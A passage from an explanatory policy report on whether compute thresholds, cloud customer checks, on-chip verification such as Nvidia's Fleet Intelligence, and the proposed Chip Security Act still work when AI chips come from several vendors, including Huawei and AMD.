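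A split could also reduce what outsiders can learn about Chinese AI. Public repositories show which Ascend chips Huawei's programmers support, which operations are still missing and how quickly they fix bugs. After a split, Chinese developers might keep publishing on Chinese sites, but if they stopped, American analysts would have to rely more on company announcements and leaks, which have already proved hard to check when they concern training runs.

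American companies would lose code too, because AMD's engineers use TileLang and DeepSeek publishes libraries for Nvidia's GPUs. A rule that forced American engineers to leave shared projects would make it harder for them to influence or fix software their employers use.

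## Do compute thresholds, cloud checks and on-chip safeguards work when there are many vendors?

Most rules that govern AI through compute apply to training runs, data centres or chips, not software. Governments wrote many of them while Nvidia supplied most of the hardware. Whether a rule still works with several vendors depends mainly on how much it relies on the chipmaker.

| Tool | Tied to one vendor's hardware? | Tied to one vendor's software? |
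|---|---|---|
| Legal threshold in FLOP | No | No |
| Cloud licences and customer checks | No | No |
| On-site inspection | No | No |
| Location estimate from network delay | Partly, to prove which chip is answering | Yes, in Nvidia's version |
| Cryptographic check of the chip's firmware | Yes | Yes |
| Timing tests of how busy a chip is | Yes, each design needs its own calibration | Yes, in the published version |
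| Controls on chip factories and memory | No | No |

### Counting operations on different chips

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer has extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. None of these laws names a chip vendor, but they treat developers equally only if all developers count operations the same way.

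The formula based on the model's design (6 × active parameters × tokens) gives the same answer for every chip. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s or Ascends. Problems start when a regulator checks that figure against the hardware. The table shows the same run on H100s in two number formats, BF16 (16 bits) and FP8 (8 bits), with assumed utilisation.

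| | BF16 | FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, trillion operations per second | 989 | 1,979 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30% |
| GPU-hours | 8.4 million | 5.6 million |
| FLOP from the model's design | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware estimate using the BF16 figures | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 0.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware estimate using the FP8 figures | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

An inspector who knew only the GPU-hours and guessed the wrong format would put the FP8 run a third too low, below the European threshold, or the BF16 run 50 per cent too high. Both errors exceed the 30 per cent that the European Commission accepts. On Huawei's 910C, which has no FP8 circuits, the run would take about 15 million chip-hours at 30 per cent utilisation. A developer that uses several chips or formats therefore has to log the hours for each combination of chip and format. California's total also includes later stages such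 as reinforcement learning, so if one vendor's chips generate attempts at tasks while another's update the model, the developer has to add up the work of both.

Data sheets can also mislead. Nvidia's headline BF16 figure for the H100 is twice the one in the table, because it assumes a pattern of zeros in the matrices that developers rarely use in training. On chips with little memory, developers often repeat the forward pass instead of storing its intermediate results, which can raise the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The run above would then come to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Unless regulators specify whether repeated operations count, the same model could cross a threshold on one vendor's chips and stay below it on another's.

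The EU's definition of a floating-point operation does not depend on precision, so an eight-bit (FP8) multiplication counts as much as a 32-bit one. Equal counting suits a rule about what models can do, because developers use FP8 to get nearly the same model from less chip time.

Small differences in counting compute already matter for Chinese models. Training Meituan's LongCat-2.0 took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual formula, almost exactly the European threshold. Outsiders can calculate this without knowing who built Meituan's chips, but they have to trust the token count on the model card. Hardware records would provide a second check, but the audit of models on Hugging Face found no sign of any chip vendor for more than 40 per cent of them.

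### Checks at the data centre

A cloud provider knows who its customers are and how many chips they rent, whoever made the chips, and the US Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access uses that knowledge. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier of advanced chips needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is processing speed multiplied by the bit length of the operations, and the department also applies this measure to individual chips.

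An H100 is about twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, so its TPP is about 15,800 in either format. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s. The same arithmetic gives about 570 of AMD's MI300X chips, 330 of Google's TPUv7 or 1,000 of Huawei's 910C. A customer just under the limit could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 13 months in BF16, or eight and a half months in FP8, at the utilisation assumed above. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take ten times as long.

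TPP doesn't account for utilisation, so a TPP limit allows more training on chips with better software. Judging by the 2024 matrix multiplication tests, a group of MI300X chips at the limit would have done about a third less matrix multiplication than H100s with the same TPP. That gap shrinks as AMD's software improves, even if the rule stays the same.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to linked centres that share work. It also covers chips already installed, so an operator that later takes on a large Chinese customer may need a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that BIS will presume a supplier knows of a prohibited use if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that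 the rule also covers foreign companies that rent chips to train models for Chinese customers. None of these checks requires special software on the chip.

The weak point of restrictions on remote access is their legal authority. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, and had supported a bill to extend its powers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Congress may settle the matter. The AI Overwatch Act, which leaders of both chambers agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, has its own provisions on remote access, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Bloomberg, December 2026).

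More chip designers do not always mean more companies to supervise. Google and Amazon have mostly kept the chips they design, so a regulator could get chip and customer records from the same company. Supervision will get more complicated if Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPU, sells it to outside customers, as Epoch AI notes Broadcom plans to do.

Nvidia can also impose its own rules, but their force depends heavily on its market position. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud providers to keep Chinese customers below half of their business on new contracts. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not confirm this and that no written version has appeared. A cloud company that can run its customers' code on AMD's chips has less reason to obey such an instruction. Being able to switch to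 AMD does not weaken a licence requirement that covers both vendors' chips.

### Nvidia's location software

Smuggling is harder to detect from customer records, because the buyer may have moved the chips. Nvidia's answer is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data centres. The operator installs a small program on its servers that reads each GPU's temperature, power use, errors and activity, and sends the data to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia has published the program's source code so that customers can check what it collects.

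Nvidia's technology estimates a chip's location from the time a message takes to travel between the customer's machine and Nvidia's servers, according to *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, a Reuters report from December 2025. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the request must have come from within 1,000 kilometres. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be congested or the route indirect. If a server near Singapore gets a fast reply from a chip there, the method can show that the chip is not in Beijing, but it could hardly distinguish Hong Kong from neighbouring Shenzhen.

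Network delay shows where the replying machine is, so Nvidia also needs to know that the reply came from the right GPU. Its newer chips can prove this by attestation, in which the GPU measures its own firmware and settings and signs the result with a certificate that traces back to a key Nvidia controls. Another Nvidia service compares the measurements with reference values recorded when Nvidia built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

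Attestation, the strongest part of Fleet Intelligence, works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The service can monitor older Hopper chips but cannot attest them. These include the H200, the best GPU that the United States has licensed for Chinese customers.

Nvidia announced the service in December 2025 as opt-in. In November 2026 it began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to enrol if they wanted to be official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds (specialised AI cloud companies) outside the United States. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs at that point. That is a small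 share of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 alone.

TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for companies that fail to comply. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) objects that even a correct location would not show who was using the chip over the internet. A regulator concerned with both smuggling and rented compute therefore needs customer checks as well as location checks.

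### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of chip verification from every American vendor. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, and by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the defence bill. It was not yet law because both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

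The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. Under the March text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the customer's site. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown. Some American news reports described the bill as a location-tracking mandate, which overstates what the March text required.

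This flexibility makes the bill workable for several vendors. If the Commerce Department allows it, AMD could begin with inspections while it develops a technical system, without having to copy Nvidia's. But inspections and cryptographic checks provide very different levels of assurance. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, reasonably objects that inspectors will learn less from predictable visits than from unannounced ones.

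The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Its decision a few weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence abroad supports Foster's account, at least for Nvidia's own newer chips, but it is weak evidence of how quickly a smaller vendor could do the same.

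### A test that does not trust the chip

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tried to measure GPU activity without relying on the maker's keys or firmware. They note that researchers have broken several chip makers' protected computing systems. In their design, a remote computer sends the GPU a puzzle containing a fresh random number, then checks the answer and how long it took to arrive. A correct but late answer suggests that the GPU was busy with other work.

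| Puzzle | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search for an input whose hash falls below a target | Parallel work and memory | A larger language model on the same GPU caused a longer delay |
| Long chains of squarings, in which each step needs the last | Ordinary arithmetic circuits | Much steadier times than the search, with clear delays under load |
| Multiplication of large random matrices | Tensor Cores | Delays grew with the size of the competing model |
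| Hash of a large block of data stored in GPU memory | Whether the data is still there | Over 350 milliseconds slower when the data had moved to the computer's main memory |

The matrix puzzle relies on the fact that checking a matrix multiplication is much easier than doing it. To test whether C = A × B, the challenger picks a random vector x and compares A(Bx) with Cx. For the 32,768 by 32,768 matrices in the experiment, the full multiplication takes about 7 × 10¹³ operations, while five such checks take about 3 × 10¹⁰, roughly 2,200 times fewer. With exact arithmetic and random vectors of zeros and ones, a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five. But chips round their results, so the challenger has to accept small differences, and the right tolerance may vary between vendors.

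Of the four puzzles, the memory test was the most practical. Monfared and colleagues filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and sent challenges at random moments within two minutes. When they also loaded a 72-billion-parameter language model, there was no room for both, so part of the test data moved to main memory, and the resulting delay made this detectable. Unlike the other three puzzles, the test used almost no extra power and hardly slowed models that still fitted. But 60 gigabytes is three-quarters of a standard H100's memory, so reserving it would be a major drawback for a company that wants to train a large model.

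The experiments used two Nvidia GPUs, the T4 and the H100, and tested the puzzles against inference, not training. They do not show that the method can distinguish a forbidden training run from permitted inference. Monfared and colleagues also did not set a threshold for raising an alarm or measure how often the method would wrongly flag an honest user or miss a violation. They describe it as a source of evidence for future schemes, and the results support little more than that.

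The method needs no trusted firmware, but it still depends on Nvidia. All its kernels are written in CUDA, and some use Nvidia's own libraries. It also identifies a GPU model by its rounding errors, which depend partly on the kernels Nvidia's math libraries select. A new library version could change the pattern of errors, and another vendor's chip would need its own reference pattern.

### More chips to certify, one place to count

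On-chip verification requires more work with each additional vendor. AMD would have to put keys in its chips, publish reference values for its firmware and arrange for someone to check them. Auditors would have to look for weaknesses in AMD's design as well as Nvidia's, and do so again for each generation. Timing tests could need even more calibration, because chips with the same name may differ. Huawei's 950PR has variants with different numbers of cores, so an honest user might fail a test calibrated for another variant.

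Uneven rules could also distort the market. If only Nvidia requires monitoring, customers who object to the loss of privacy can buy from AMD instead, and portable software makes switching easier. The Chip Security Act would reduce this difference by binding all American vendors.

Relying on one vendor also has dangers. A flaw in Nvidia's keys or firmware would weaken the monitoring of most of the world's AI compute at once. Nvidia also earns money from the customers it checks. Jensen Huang said in November that Nvidia had "counted every one" of the GPUs deployed by Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for suspected smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, but a government would have good reason to want someone other than the seller to confirm the count.

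Open software could make some of the compute accounting easier. PyTorch already includes a counter that works at the dispatcher level, before operations reach a backend. It calculates the number of operations from matrix shapes, so a matrix multiplication gets the same count on an Nvidia GPU, an AMD GPU or an Ascend. An outside auditor can read the code, and regulators could agree on one version for several vendors.

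The counter misses custom kernels unless their programmers supply a formula for the number of operations, and the largest developers write many of them. Developers also control the program and could change or disable the counter. A shared counter would therefore help honest companies report consistently, but a regulator that suspected a false report would still need chip inventories, electricity records or an inspection.

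### Factories, memory and power

Regulators can also act before a chip has any software. In January 2025 BIS added checks for chip factories and packaging companies in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, and the November 2026 rule tightened them. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres. A factory now needs a licence to export such a chip to any destination if BIS has neither approved nor authorised its designer. Ten new chip designers would mean ten more companies to assess, but most would still need TSMC to make their chips. The December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory also apply regardless of whether the buyer plans to run CUDA, JAX or CANN.

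Electricity use is another measure that does not depend on the vendor. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power consumption. Switching to less efficient chips would make a large cluster easier to notice, because they draw more power for the same training run. But power readings cannot show what the cluster is computing, and factory controls do not affect chips that customers already own.

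### Vendors outside the cooperating countries

Google, Amazon, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, so American law can require the same records or safeguards from each of them. European and Asian governments that cooperate with the United States could require the same from their own chip designers. Adding vendors in these countries mostly adds administrative work.

The United States cannot make Huawei put an American-approved location system in its chips. American guidance against using Ascend chips may deter a multinational cloud company, but a Chinese one that serves only Chinese customers has little reason to follow it. The European threshold can still apply if the developer offers its model in the EU, but EU regulators would have to accept the developer's own figures or rely on Chinese authorities to check them.

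Compute thresholds, cloud checks and on-chip safeguards are where portable software matters most. As long as Huawei's Ascend chips could not run a serious training program, governments could treat Nvidia's cooperation as almost the same as control of frontier compute. That becomes less accurate as Huawei's software improves, although Huawei's shortage of chips still limits how much training can move beyond these checks.

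Any agreement with China to limit large training runs would need verification methods that both sides accepted. Neither government is likely to trust a certificate signed with a key held by the other side's chip maker. A timing test with public source code might be more acceptable, and TileLang has backends for both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. Engineers would still have to rewrite the test's puzzles, calibrate them for each chip and measure how often they give the wrong answer.
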